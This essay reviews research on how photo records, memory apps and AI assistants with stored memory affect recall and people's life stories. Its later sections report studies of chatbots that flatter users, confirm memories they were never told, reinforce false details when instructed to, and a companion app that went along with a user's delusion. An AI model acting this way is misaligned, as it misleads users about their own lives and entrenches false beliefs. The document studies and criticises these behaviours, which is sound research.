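Chris Martin, a psychologist at Florida State University, and researchers at the University of Toronto tested the HippoCamera app on older adults for *A smartphone intervention that enhances real-world memory* (2022). Thomas (2023), in *Chris Martin discusses his memory-improving smartphone app*, reports that regular users recalled everyday experiences in over 50% more detail. According to NR Times' *How HippoCamera app supports memory recall*, the comparison was with events that people had recorded but never replayed, and some of the events were six months old. This comparison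 makes it easier to separate the effect of replaying a clip from the effect of making it.

The app's developers have since tried it in a residential home and in a fully remote study. Barense and Hong (2025) announce this work in a short conference abstract, *An easy‐to‐use smartphone intervention that improves memory for real‐world recent events*, and say the app can improve both memory and mood. The abstract gives no figures, so it adds little to the 2022 result.

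Some of the 50% difference may arise because replaying one clip makes a person worse at remembering the clips she doesn't replay. To separate that loss from the gain for replayed clips, researchers need to compare both with a third group of events that the replaying is unlikely to have affected.

### Forgetting what the review left out

In a 1994 experiment by Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, people studied pairs of words such as "Fruit–Orange" and "Tree–Hickory". They then practised recalling half of the words from half of the categories, with hints such as "Fruit–Or". In the final test, they recalled the practised fruits best, but they recalled the unpractised fruits less well than words from categories they hadn't practised at all. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

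The experiment produces three classes of item. Some are reviewed, some are unreviewed but related to the reviewed ones, and some are unrelated and serve as a baseline. Two subtractions then separate the gain from the loss:

benefit = recall of reviewed items − recall of baseline items

forgetting = recall of baseline items − recall of related unreviewed items

*Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) reports six experiments that applied this method to the idea of an end-of-day review, with students at the University of Essex. In the first, 80 students toured the campus. At each of eight main locations, a guide pointed out six objects and made a remark about each, such as that the campus had 72 identical benches. Half the students then saw photos of three objects from each of four locations and tried to recall each object's name and the guide's remark about it.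 About 15 minutes later, they listed the objects they remembered from each location.

These students recalled 79.8% of the objects they had reviewed, 52.9% of the other objects at the same locations, and 59.7% of the objects at locations they hadn't reviewed. Reviewing therefore improved recall of the reviewed objects by 20.1 percentage points and caused 6.8 points of forgetting for the other objects at those locations. Students who did no review recalled 63.5% of the objects, which didn't differ significantly from the 59.7% baseline.

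In the second experiment, 40 students went on a scavenger hunt. For each category, such as "something orange", they photographed six things and recorded a comment about each one. Forgetting still occurred, even though the students had chosen the objects themselves. Other experiments varied how many items people reviewed in each category. The table gives the percentage of items recalled, with an asterisk where the forgetting was too small to be statistically significant.

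| Task | Reviewed per category | Reviewed | Baseline | Related, unreviewed | Benefit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus tour, same day | 3 of 6 | 79.8 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 20.1 | 6.8 |
| Campus tour, a week later | 3 of 6 | 65.8 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 21.7 | 3.7* |
| First scavenger hunt | 3 of 6 | 79.8 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Word pairs | 1 of 6 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 46.1 | 37.4 | 4.0* |
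| Word pairs | 5 of 6 | 74.1 | 53.3 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| Second scavenger hunt | 1 of 6 | 85.0 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 20.6 | 0.1* |
| Second scavenger hunt | 5 of 6 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Reviewing a single item caused little or no forgetting of the others in its category, even when students reviewed it six times, but reviewing five of the six items caused substantial forgetting of the sixth. So a phone that shows its owner one picture from a holiday probably does little harm to their memory of the rest, but a montage of nearly everything except the quarrel might make the quarrel harder to recall.

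The benefit was also much more reliable than the forgetting. It appeared in every group and was as large a week after the campus tour as on the same day. The forgetting was no longer significant after a week, though Cinel and colleagues cite other studies in which it lasted for days. It was also not significant in one group that practised three of six words, the usual arrangement. Across all the experiments, the benefit averaged around 25 percentage points and the forgetting around 8.

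#### Choosing what to forget

In the fifth experiment, the students had some control over the review. They photographed nine things for each of nine categories, then marked three in each category to remember and three to forget. Marking something to forget had no effect by itself. Without any review, students recalled 47.1% of the items marked to forget and 47.9% of the unmarked ones.

For some categories, the software then had students practise everything except the items they wanted to forget, and their recall of the unwanted items fell to 35.7%. For others, the practice was designed only to strengthen the three favourites. Recall of the unwanted items still fell, to 39.4%, which wasn't significantly different from the result of the first schedule. The students had marked these items as unwanted, but an app that picks the favourites by itself could have the same effect on something its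 owner wanted to keep.

The sixth experiment makes this result look less secure. Students now got a hint for each item, such as the first two letters of "alarm". They recalled 36.7% of the unwanted items after the forgetting schedule and 43.3% without any review, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Cinel and colleagues count the experiment as a success because 36.7% was significantly below the 50.6% for unmarked items that nobody had reviewed. But students chose which items to mark for forgetting, and they may have picked dull objects that they would have forgotten anyway, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review.

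#### Why it happens

Psychologists disagree about why recalling one memory can make related ones harder to recall. One explanation is that people suppress competing memories when they try to recall a particular one. Someone trying to recall "orange" as an example of a fruit suppresses "banana", which is then harder to recall. Another explanation is that practice recalling "orange" strengthens its link to "fruit" but leaves the memory of "banana" unchanged. "Orange" then comes to mind first and interferes with recalling "banana".

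In one experiment that favours the suppression account, people practised "Red–Blood". Afterwards, they were worse at recalling "strawberry" even when the cue was "food", although they had never practised any food words. Competition for the cue "red" doesn't easily explain that. According to a third account, people at the test mentally return to the practice session rather than the original event, and recall what they practised there.

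If reviewing the late nights suppresses Nadia's memory of the lunch at which her colleague praised her explanations, she may struggle to remember it whatever cue she gets. If memories of the late nights only compete with it, the colleague's name might be enough to bring it back.

Simply looking at pictures may not cause forgetting. Students in the Essex experiments had to recall a name and a remark for every photo, and in earlier laboratory work, people who only saw some items again, without having to recall them, didn't forget the others. Someone who idly watches a montage is probably at less risk than someone who tells a friend the story behind each picture. Answering an assistant's question, such as "What happened that night?", is also more like the experiments than watching a montage is, because the user has to search her memory.

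### When a review adds something false

Reviewing a record can also lead people to remember things they didn't experience. St. Jacques and Schacter (2013), in *Modifying Memory*, sent 42 people around two adjoining museums at Harvard with cameras that took a picture every 15 seconds. The tour had 32 parts, each with six stops, such as a display case or a video. Another version of the tour covered the same exhibits, but two of the stops in each part were different.

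Two days later, participants watched short sequences of photos from three-quarters of their tour. After each sequence, they saw a photo of a stop from the other version of the tour and judged whether it was related to what they had just watched. Two days after that, they tried to pick out what they had really seen on their own tour. In the first study, they judged photos in pairs, and a pair was false if one of its photos came from the other version of the tour.

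A second study, with 41 people, used single photos that showed some parts of the tour from the visitor's own viewpoint and others from an unusual angle or height. The table gives the percentage of true and false items that people accepted as part of their own tour.

| Part of the tour | True accepted | False accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, not reviewed | 65 | 38 | 27 |
| Study 1, reviewed in the original order | 77 | 64 | 13 |
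| Study 1, reviewed in a changed order | 71 | 59 | 12 |
| Study 2, own viewpoint, not reviewed | 72 | 29 | 43 |
| Study 2, own viewpoint, reviewed | 80 | 52 | 28 |

Reviewing made people better at recognizing what they had seen, but it increased their mistakes by more, so they ended up worse at distinguishing their own tour from the other one (last column). In the second study, reviewing also made people more confident when they wrongly accepted a photo, but not when they were right.

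People may have recognized the false stops because they had seen them in photos two days earlier and forgotten where. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of reviewing from that of seeing the extra photo, because people got both or neither. But they saw an extra photo whether or not the review matched their own visit, and a closer match still led to more true and false recognition. In the second study, this happened mainly among people who said the matching photos made them relive the visit more. St. Jacques and Schacter conclude that a vivid reminder strengthens a memory but also makes it easier for new material to become part of it.

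St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013), in *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory*, used a similar museum tour to study brain activity while people were reminded of their visit. They, too, treat the distortion as a side effect of a useful ability to update memories. St Jacques, Montgomery and Schacter (2014), in *Modifying Memory for a Museum Tour in Older Adults*, found that reminders improved older people's memories less than younger people's, and also distorted them less.

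A similar mixture can occur outside a laboratory when wedding guests share an album. If a guest named Derek scrolls through it, he sees his own pictures next to pictures of a speech he missed while he was outside with his daughter. A year later he may remember hearing the speech. That mistake probably wouldn't change his life story, since he was at the wedding, but he could also come to remember a conversation or an apology that somebody else heard.

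*Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* points out another way written records can cause errors. A diary depends on the writer's own memory, so patients who write down a mistaken memory and then practise recalling it may strengthen the mistake. Researchers can't easily check a diary entry by itself, but they can compare it with pictures from a camera, as long as nobody has altered the pictures.

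### Edited pictures and leading questions

AI tools now let people alter a photo or turn it into a video in seconds. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested what this does to memory with 200 people in four groups. Everyone first looked at ordinary images. After a break, one group saw the same images again, while the other three saw, respectively, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, and AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The group that saw videos of the edited images reported about twice as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and was the most confident in them of all four groups.

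The images weren't from the participants' own lives. A person knows more about her own birthday party than about a stranger's, so she might notice an extra guest. But she may also have less reason to suspect a picture on her own phone, especially if she removed an ex-partner from it three years ago and has forgotten.

A chatbot can mislead people without any pictures. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions from a language-model chatbot. Five of the questions contained a false detail, such as a mention of the robbers' car when they had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them.

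People who talked to this chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a survey. A week later, the chatbot group still had about as many. The comparison with the survey suggests the chatbot's agreement made the false details more convincing. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary assistant has this effect.

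But an assistant that relies on an inaccurate memory could ask a misleading question by accident. Derek's summary called him a runner because he had once asked for a running plan. Suppose the assistant asks, "How did running help you cope when the warehouse closed?", which assumes he kept it up. He may reply that he never got past the second week. But if he went out a few times that autumn and remembers it only vaguely, he may say that running cleared his head, and the assistant may tell him that was wise. He would then have a pleasant false memory, supported by his own words in the assistant's records.

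### From campus objects to a working life

Most of these experiments test memory for things that hardly matter to the person, such as a bench or a display case, a few hours to a few months later. Studies of people's own days also tend to sample ordinary ones. The schizophrenia study, for instance, covered only a few events from a brief period, and most were trivial and had little to do with the patients' sense of who they were. People are unlikely to forget something as important as a child's operation because their phone keeps reminding them of an ordinary meal.

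Psychologists have also found retrieval-induced forgetting for older personal memories, including ones that participants recalled themselves in response to cues such as "happy". Cinel and colleagues discuss evidence that the effect tends to be weaker when people have already connected the items in their minds. Events that Nadia has linked as cause and effect may therefore help keep each other accessible, but the lunch with her colleague never became part of any story and has no such links to protect it.

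The effect may also depend on how broad the question is. Reviewing one object from the library might make it harder for a student to list the others when asked about the library, but it could help when the student is asked for everything on campus, by reminding them that the tour went to the library at all. Similarly, pictures of late nights might help Nadia talk about the firm when a friend asks what she did in her thirties, but make the good lunches harder to recall when the friend asks what the firm was like.

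Apps and assistants can also show people the same records repeatedly for years. In the campus tour experiment, the forgetting had faded a week after one review, but a phone might show Nadia the late nights again every few weeks, before her memory of the lunches had recovered. None of these experiments tests that. There is better evidence that reviewing something strengthens memory of it, which could change her story even if she forgets nothing. When a pupil asks Nadia why she left law, she will probably think of the late nights first and may answer before she remembers the lunches.

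## Telling one's story with a record and an assistant

When a pupil asks Nadia why she left law, she can answer only from memory. If she asks her assistant to help with the question, it searches the record and suggests how to interpret it.

### From stored notes to an interpretation

Suppose the school newsletter is printing a paragraph on how each teacher came to the job. Nadia types, "Help me explain why I left law." That request is the prompt, and it steers the search towards the firm and away from the classroom. The software then selects stored items that are close in meaning to her words, and most of them are complaints about her workload. The language model uses these to draft a sentence: "After nine years in a job that took everything, Nadia chose work that gives something back." Nadia never typed anything like that. The model turned her complaints about a run of bad evenings into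 a motive and added a moral.

Nadia can accept the sentence, change it or delete it. Accepting it takes the least effort, and she may paste it in only because the newsletter goes to print at four. To change it, she has to notice that something is wrong, remember what is missing and find better words. If "took everything" makes her think of the trainees she enjoyed teaching, the bad draft has helped her understand why she left.

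A diary can help with this too, since people often work out what they feel by writing it down. Osler notes that a chatbot, unlike a diary, responds. It picks up some points and ignores others, asks questions and offers its own interpretations. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou write that a human assistant has their own standpoint, while an AI assistant has only the user's context to work from. They also discuss a proposed standard that AI assistants should avoid actions that would surprise the user. That is sensible for booking a restaurant, but in a life story it would favour the interpretation Nadia already expects, and the thought about the trainees was useful partly because it surprised her.

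### Reminders that leave the meaning to the user

Older tools for reminiscing prompted people and selected some of the material but did not interpret it. Pensieve, a system from 2010, emailed people either something they had posted on social media or a general question about common life experiences. Peesapati and Schwanda analysed data from 91 users over five months. People valued the unexpected reminders and the chance to write about what they remembered. They responded more often to prompts that were shorter, more general or contained their own photos. But when people responded to a photo, they tended to write more about details such as who was in it and where they were, and less of a story.

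A broad question may work well because the user has to decide what the answer will be about. Nadia could take "Tell me about a teacher you remember" in any direction. An assistant that has read her old chats would be more likely to ask, "How did burnout lead you to teaching?", which already contains a plot. Response counts show which kind of question gets people writing, but they can't show which kind produces the better story.

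Echo, a smartphone app, had people record everyday experiences and reflect on them later. Reflecting on the past without any technology is good for psychological well-being, and Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues (2013) report in *Echoes from the past* that using the app had the same benefit. Mood might complicate this, because people who feel low tend to remember unhappy things, although some deliberately think of happy ones to cheer themselves up.

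With Echo, the user supplies both the original entry and the later reflection. A woman who wrote "humiliated in front of everyone" in March can add in June that nobody else seems to remember it. A researcher could compare the two entries to see how her interpretation changed. Measuring only her well-being wouldn't reveal this, since she could feel better while telling the same story.

### Tools that suggest an interpretation

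There is less research on what happens to people's stories when software helps tell them. *AI-Mediated Self* sorted its 102 papers by how they understood the self. Thirty treated it as a narrative identity, the smallest of the six categories. The largest category had 59 papers, which treated the self as a set of psychological needs and abilities, such as confidence in doing a task. Papers could belong to more than one category.

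Not all of the 30 papers are about people telling their life stories with an assistant. Some are about patients reporting their pain or simulations of the dead. The review may also have missed relevant papers, because it covered only 15 conferences and journals and searched for words such as "self", "identity" and "agency". Its search ended on 10 July 2025, about three months after ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in the background, so it is very unlikely to have found long-term studies of that feature.

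Researchers often ask people to write about a past event, a goal or their future self, then measure things like well-being, sense of control or how connected people feel to that future self. The studies closest to Nadia's newsletter paragraph are about American teenagers' personal essays for college applications. According to the review, Fitzsimons and colleagues found that essays students wrote with a language model were less meaningful to them and represented them less well than essays they wrote alone. Yet the students thought the AI essays were higher quality, which made some of them less confident in their own abilities.

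A student in that position might submit a story because it sounds better than the true one. She is writing for an admissions officer, so she may keep a different version for herself. But people come to believe things they repeat, and she may have to repeat the story at an interview. In another study of identity-related writing, Wise and colleagues found that young adults often turned to AI when working with friends or family proved difficult. The researchers thought AI could guide deeper self-exploration but worried that it would be a "cop-out" from valuable conversations with people.

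*AI-Mediated Self* distinguishes improving an essay from helping a person decide what the essay should express. Someone who grades only the finished essay could give full credit to a tool that improved it but kept the person from deciding what it should express.

Other tools in the review influence interpretation through their design. ReminiBuddy has two AI characters, a young one that brings up cheerful memories and an old one that encourages contemplation. A woman who describes her first flat to both might end up telling the young one a funny story about the damp and the old one a sad story about the friend she lived with. NoRe turns journal entries into personalized music, which can help people notice feelings they weren't aware of. The music could also suggest feelings they didn't have, as it can in a photo montage.

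A text's format may affect whether people treat it as their own voice. Jeon and colleagues found that people experienced letters from a simulated future self as coming from themselves, but often saw chat agents as friends or counsellors. If that holds more widely, Nadia might find a claim harder to dispute in a first-person draft than in a chatbot's reply.

People can also feel that they have learned something about themselves when they haven't. Kollerup and colleagues tested conversational agents that encourage people to reflect on their health. The agents made people more confident, but some of that confidence was unjustified. Users overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and delayed getting medical help.

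### When the user gives way

The philosopher Eleanor Byrne uses the term "narrative deference" for cases in which one person has authority over how another person's experience is told, and that experience is central to the other's self-narrative. A man who remembers nothing of his month in intensive care might rely on his wife's account of it. He has little choice, and her account may be excellent. But if she always tells it as the month he nearly left her, he has no memories of his own to compare with her version.

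Nadia defers to the assistant in this sense when she lets it decide why she resigned, especially if she had another reason in mind and drops it. She is only consulting a record when she asks for help with a fact, even if the assistant tells her that she resigned in May and she had thought it was June.

Osler extends the idea to chatbots. People often talk to a chatbot as if it were another person, while also trusting it as an impartial machine that has learned from vast amounts of data. Nadia would take a friend's view of her resignation as one person's opinion, but the same view from a chatbot can look like the result of an analysis. Osler argues that chatbots, which learn from text full of stereotypes, may nudge people towards the stories their culture expects, and that their apparent impartiality makes this bias harder to spot. For example, a chatbot might suggest that Nadia left her law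 firm at thirty-five because she wanted a better balance between work and family, though she never mentioned wanting one.

Osler grants that a chatbot can't narrate an experience its user has forgotten, because it wasn't there. That is less reassuring when the assistant has memory. Derek's assistant has no direct record of him looking at bookkeeping courses in July, but it may still have the conversation. If Derek has forgotten it, his position is somewhat like that of the man in intensive care, although that man's wife was at his bedside and the assistant has only a few typed lines.

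*When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026) is a first-hand account of accepting such a description. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT gave Blashki, a doctor in Melbourne, a summary of 909 conversations. The summary had three themes: building AI tools for general practice, writing and teaching about planetary health, and creative time with his family. He found it uncomfortably accurate. It bothered him that he had accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict. He hadn't done any of the thinking that self-knowledge usually requires.

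This is one man's anecdote, and he questioned the summary in print soon afterwards. He also sees possible benefits, such as software that detects signs of burnout before the user does. His case still suggests that an accurate summary can make people less careful. He could easily have spotted a false theme, but it would have been harder to ask whether those three themes fairly represented his year or only what he used ChatGPT for.

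An assistant could also come closer than a photo montage to narrative gaslighting, which undermines people's trust in their own account of their lives. In Fabry's cases, someone disputes what a person remembers or how they interpret it, which may make the person easier to manipulate. An assistant can dispute a person's account in a way that a montage can't. Suppose Nadia writes that she loved training the junior lawyers, and the assistant replies that in her earlier messages she described herself as unhappy throughout that period. Because she did write those messages, she may start to wonder whether she invented the good parts.

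An assistant can challenge Nadia's account without gaslighting her. If she claimed that she never complained about the firm, the assistant would be right to show her the complaints, and she ought to become less sure of that claim. The correction becomes harmful when it makes her doubt her judgment about everything else. Even if a dated message shows that she was unhappy on a Tuesday night in November, it can't show that she was wrong about the Wednesday lunch.

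### When the assistant gives way

Osler also worries about the opposite problem, that people may have too much control over their stories. Friends and relatives often act as a check. Her sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but might doubt her if she called herself a quiet one. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users rarely challenges them this way. A person can get it to confirm a story that other people wouldn't by choosing what to tell it and how to ask, and the confirmation may feel as though it came from someone else.

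Her example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his AI girlfriend on the companion app Replika reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later found he was suffering from psychosis. The case shows that a chatbot can go along with a delusion, but we can't tell from it how much the chatbot contributed, because Chail might have acted without it.

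Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users sycophancy. Agreement isn't always a fault. If a user says her manager bullied her and describes clear bullying, an assistant should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or questioned.

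They also examined a common explanation for models' tendency to agree with users, which is that people reward it when rating answers. In three collections of human ratings, people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In a set of ratings from five countries, people favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points.

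A well-meant instruction can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge that emphasized either a value or its opposite. They chose 20 values that they expected to encourage agreement. By the end of training, emphasizing a value had produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing its opposite in all 20 cases, by about 3 percentage points on average. The gap was 6 points for supportiveness and 4.7 for a value they call narrative integrity. An assistant trained to respect the way people tell their own lives could leave a false account uncorrected.

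### Whether stored information increases sycophancy

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

Next, they asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, ending each request with some version of "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had already judged that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic when the model had no information about the user, and by how many percentage points adding information changed that rate.

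| Model | No information about the user | Change with the user's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from, even though the conversations contained at least as much information about the user. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the facts in it. If so, a different instruction might remove much of the problem.

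Condensing chats into memories may also make an assistant more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used one of three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats themselves. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, and the step that extracts memories from the chats added substantially to it. This may be because extraction can drop a person's doubts, such as Derek's "maybe" about bookkeeping, which leaves the model a definite position to agree with.

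The students in Jain's experiment hadn't lived through the conflicts, and no model was asked to tell a student's life story. But people also ask "Was I wrong?" about their own pasts. If stored information makes an assistant less likely to answer yes, a user trying to understand a broken friendship may hear only about the friend's faults.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages to tempt models into agreeing, including some about users' beliefs about themselves, and tested them on 14 models with different material before each message. The long conversations in the table run to about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

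| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

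A profile of the wrong user made little difference, so the increase doesn't come simply from giving a model more to read. The right profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Inserting a description of the user right before each question may therefore be the riskiest arrangement.

All 14 models became more agreeable when given a matching profile, but Claude 4.6 Opus changed by only 0.3 percentage points, while GPT-4o Mini changed by 21.4. GPT 5.1 also didn't change significantly in the student experiment. These results suggest that a model can use what it knows about someone without flattering them much more. The test used invented people and messages designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure how often real users get inappropriate agreement.

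Models also agreed inappropriately more often when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they did so an average of 34.2% of the time with these users and 14.0% with the most open ones. People often sound least open to disagreement about the parts of their life story they most need to believe. A father who writes "I did everything I could for that boy, and I won't hear otherwise" is therefore more likely to get agreement than one who writes "I've been wondering whether I did enough."

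*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that explicit profiles had the strongest influence. But most of the sycophancy it recorded wasn't specific to one kind of person. In 57.8% of instances, at least three-quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy on the same question, while only 5.5% depended on a few particular profiles. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that the wrong user's profile made little difference, but they wrote each message to suit one invented user, so another user's profile might not have fitted it.

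The same paper found that smaller models could be sycophantic even when their answers showed little sign of using the profile. So users can't rely on phrases like "as a lawyer, you'll know" to tell when stored information has affected a reply.

Two other sets of tests define problems directly relevant to self-narratives. *PersistBench* (2026) includes "identity validation" cases, in which stored memories imply how users see themselves. These cases test whether the model flatters that self-image when users ask an open question. For example, a man's profile might record that he prides himself on being honest to a fault. If he asks why his colleagues have stopped inviting him to lunch, a sycophantic assistant could tell him that many people can't handle honesty.

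*OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant will confirm memories that it doesn't have. Nadia might write, "As I told you back then, I always knew I'd end up teaching." If she never told the assistant that and it replies, "Yes, you did," it makes a new story look like one she has told before. Her belief may be true, but the reply is no evidence for it. The danger is that she will find the reply convincing, as with the misleading interview questions that increased false memories.

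### How one sentence can come back as evidence

Memory can increase both deference and flattery by bringing back the same description later, when its origin is no longer obvious. Suppose Derek and his brother quarrel about the birthday he skipped. That night Derek tells the assistant that his brother has always resented him. The assistant sympathizes and saves "Derek's brother resents him" to its memory. In the autumn, Derek is looking for work and his brother offers to lend him money. When Derek asks how to reply, the assistant suggests that he be careful, given the resentment between them.

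The assistant's warning repeats what Derek said on a bad night, without the context of that night, but he may take it as a second opinion. A friend who gave the same warning might have met the brother, or at least heard about him on other days. Because the assistant didn't question Derek's claim when he first made it, he now gets it back with what looks like outside support, and he defers to it.

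The assistant can also be the first to offer a description, as when it suggests the word "burnout" and Nadia agrees. A year later, the assistant repeats the word and she recognizes it as her own. She has now agreed with the explanation twice and it is more familiar, but neither she nor the assistant has any new information about why she left.

An assistant's old description of a person can keep shaping how he sees himself after he has changed, even if it was accurate when recorded. Someone who was shy at nineteen may still get suggestions for quiet evenings at twenty-four, and each one reinforces his view of himself as shy. He can correct the assistant only once he notices that he has changed. People often learn this from others who treat them differently.

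None of the experiments followed such a loop from start to finish. They show that stored information can make replies more agreeable, and studies of saved memories show that assistants keep statements people make about themselves. Researchers would still have to ask users to find out whether they then believe those statements more firmly.

### Other listeners, old messages and users who disagree

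People also shape each other's stories, which makes an assistant's influence look less unusual. Osler notes that relatives can bring up childhood mistakes so often that someone struggles to see themselves as an adult. A malicious partner can discourage any story in which the other person is capable or independent. Osler also thinks a chatbot might help a lonely person feel recognized. For a woman whose husband calls every decision she makes selfish, an assistant that takes her side could be an improvement, even if it would take almost anyone's side.

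Most people, though, have several listeners who disagree about what they are like. Nadia's sister remembers her as stubborn, her old teacher as timid and her former colleagues as the funny one, and she can compare these accounts. An assistant may use the same stored description of her when helping with job applications, holiday plans and late-night worries, so she has less to compare it with.

A record can also correct a flattering memory. If Derek told people he had been planning his escape from the warehouse for years, the July conversation would show him a single "maybe". This works best when he can see the dated message itself, since a summary may have changed what he said. An accurate record is of little use if the assistant has learned to agree with whatever version its user prefers instead of mentioning awkward facts.

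People sometimes reject what the software says about them. Jain and colleagues had two models guess each student's political views from the conversations and showed the students the results. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. In the other cases, they called the description inaccurate or the model hadn't inferred any views. Students tended to find the descriptions of their personality more accurate. But a vague description can fit almost anyone, and the researchers would have had to show students descriptions of other people too to rule that out.

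Disagreeing with the software can be productive. *AI-Mediated Self* describes poets who gave the language model little credit for their work but found that its rigid, repetitive lines spurred them on by giving them something to resist. Nadia could use the newsletter draft in the same way. But in another study from the review, children whose AI-generated portraits showed them as the wrong gender or age became distressed, and some blamed themselves for the mistake. Adults are presumably less easily upset, but a tired or depressed adult may be less able than the poets were to say "that's not me".

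None of these studies collected people's life stories both before they began using an assistant with memory and months or years afterward. Jain and colleagues observed real use for only two weeks, and they compared the models' answers rather than the students' stories. The college essay research compared stories, but not the same person's story over time.

A study that did both would need a comparison group, since life stories change over time anyway. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same assistant with memory on or off for a year, and interview them about their lives at the start and end without the assistant. They would also need copies of what the assistant had stored, to check whether people with memory on had picked up its phrases and explanations, and whether they had dropped the parts of their earlier stories that it never recorded.

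## Whether the record is part of the self or evidence about it

A year-long trial like that could show that an assistant's memory changes people's stories about themselves, but not whether that memory is part of who they are. If Nadia's old journals are part of who she is, someone who burns them injures her, a little as a blow to the head might. If they are only evidence about her, she has lost something valuable but is otherwise the same person. Philosophers disagree about this, largely because they disagree about what a self is.

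### Living by a story

Marya Schechtman's view, which philosophers call narrative self-constitution, is that traits, actions and experiences make someone the person she is because her self-narrative includes them (Postan, 2022, *Narrative Self-Constitution*). On this view, there is no truer self underneath for the story to get right or wrong. She doesn't have to recite the story, and much of it stays in the background, affecting how she interprets events and decides what to do. Schechtman compares making a self-narrative to cooking rather than compiling, because the ingredients change one another. Nadia's nine years at the firm, for example, mean something different in the story of a late starter than in the story of a burnt-out lawyer.

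Schechtman sets two constraints on such a story. The articulation constraint requires a person to be able to explain, when it matters, why she acted or felt as she did and how that fits the rest of her life. If Nadia says she was a teacher all along, she should be able to say what she did at the firm that counts as teaching. The reality constraint requires her story to fit the basic facts of the world she shares with other people. A man who believes he is immortal violates it, but someone who makes a small mistake and would readily correct it, like the man with the impossible memory of the moon landing, does not. People need their stories in order to make plans, keep commitments and answer for what they did, which is hard if nobody else can follow or believe those stories.

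Whether a record can oblige people to revise their stories about themselves depends on how strictly one reads the reality constraint. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed selves*, takes it to exclude only impossibilities, such as being in two places at once. Postan thinks it also excludes serious departures from events as other people experience them. Leuenberger (2024), in *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, applies it to quite small matters. A man who remembers making a witty remark at a party has to revise his story if a video shows that someone else made it.

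Leuenberger argues that recording technology gives people more facts that their accounts of themselves have to fit. She imagines a man who trusts all his text messages except those showing that he was less helpful than he thinks. He needs a good reason for the exception, and if he starts to distrust all text messages, he is further out of touch with reality. Records can end a self-deception this way, but they can also leave people less freedom to define themselves. They may also change what people argue about. A man and his wife might disagree about whether he snapped at her because of stress at work, but if he wore a headset that measured stress, they might argue about the headset instead.

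### Heersmink's argument

A record that corrects a story is working as evidence. Heersmink argues that some records do more than that:

1. Information outside the brain can, under certain conditions, be part of a person's memory.
2. Autobiographical memory is part of what makes up a person's self over time, because people build their self-narratives from it.
3. Information outside the brain can therefore be part of a person's self over time.

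The claim that a record can be part of a person's memory comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In 1998 they imagined Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up its location in the notebook, while other people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the same job as other people's biological memory.

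Otto's notebook contains general facts, such as the museum's location. Heersmink extends the idea to memories of one's own life, and his best cases involve patients. He cites Loveday and Conway's work with a patient with amnesia, for whom SenseCam pictures were better than written records at bringing back memories she couldn't otherwise reach. Loveday and Conway suggest that the pictures work well because, like memories, they are fragmentary, come in order, show brief moments from the wearer's viewpoint, and are formed without anyone deciding to make them.

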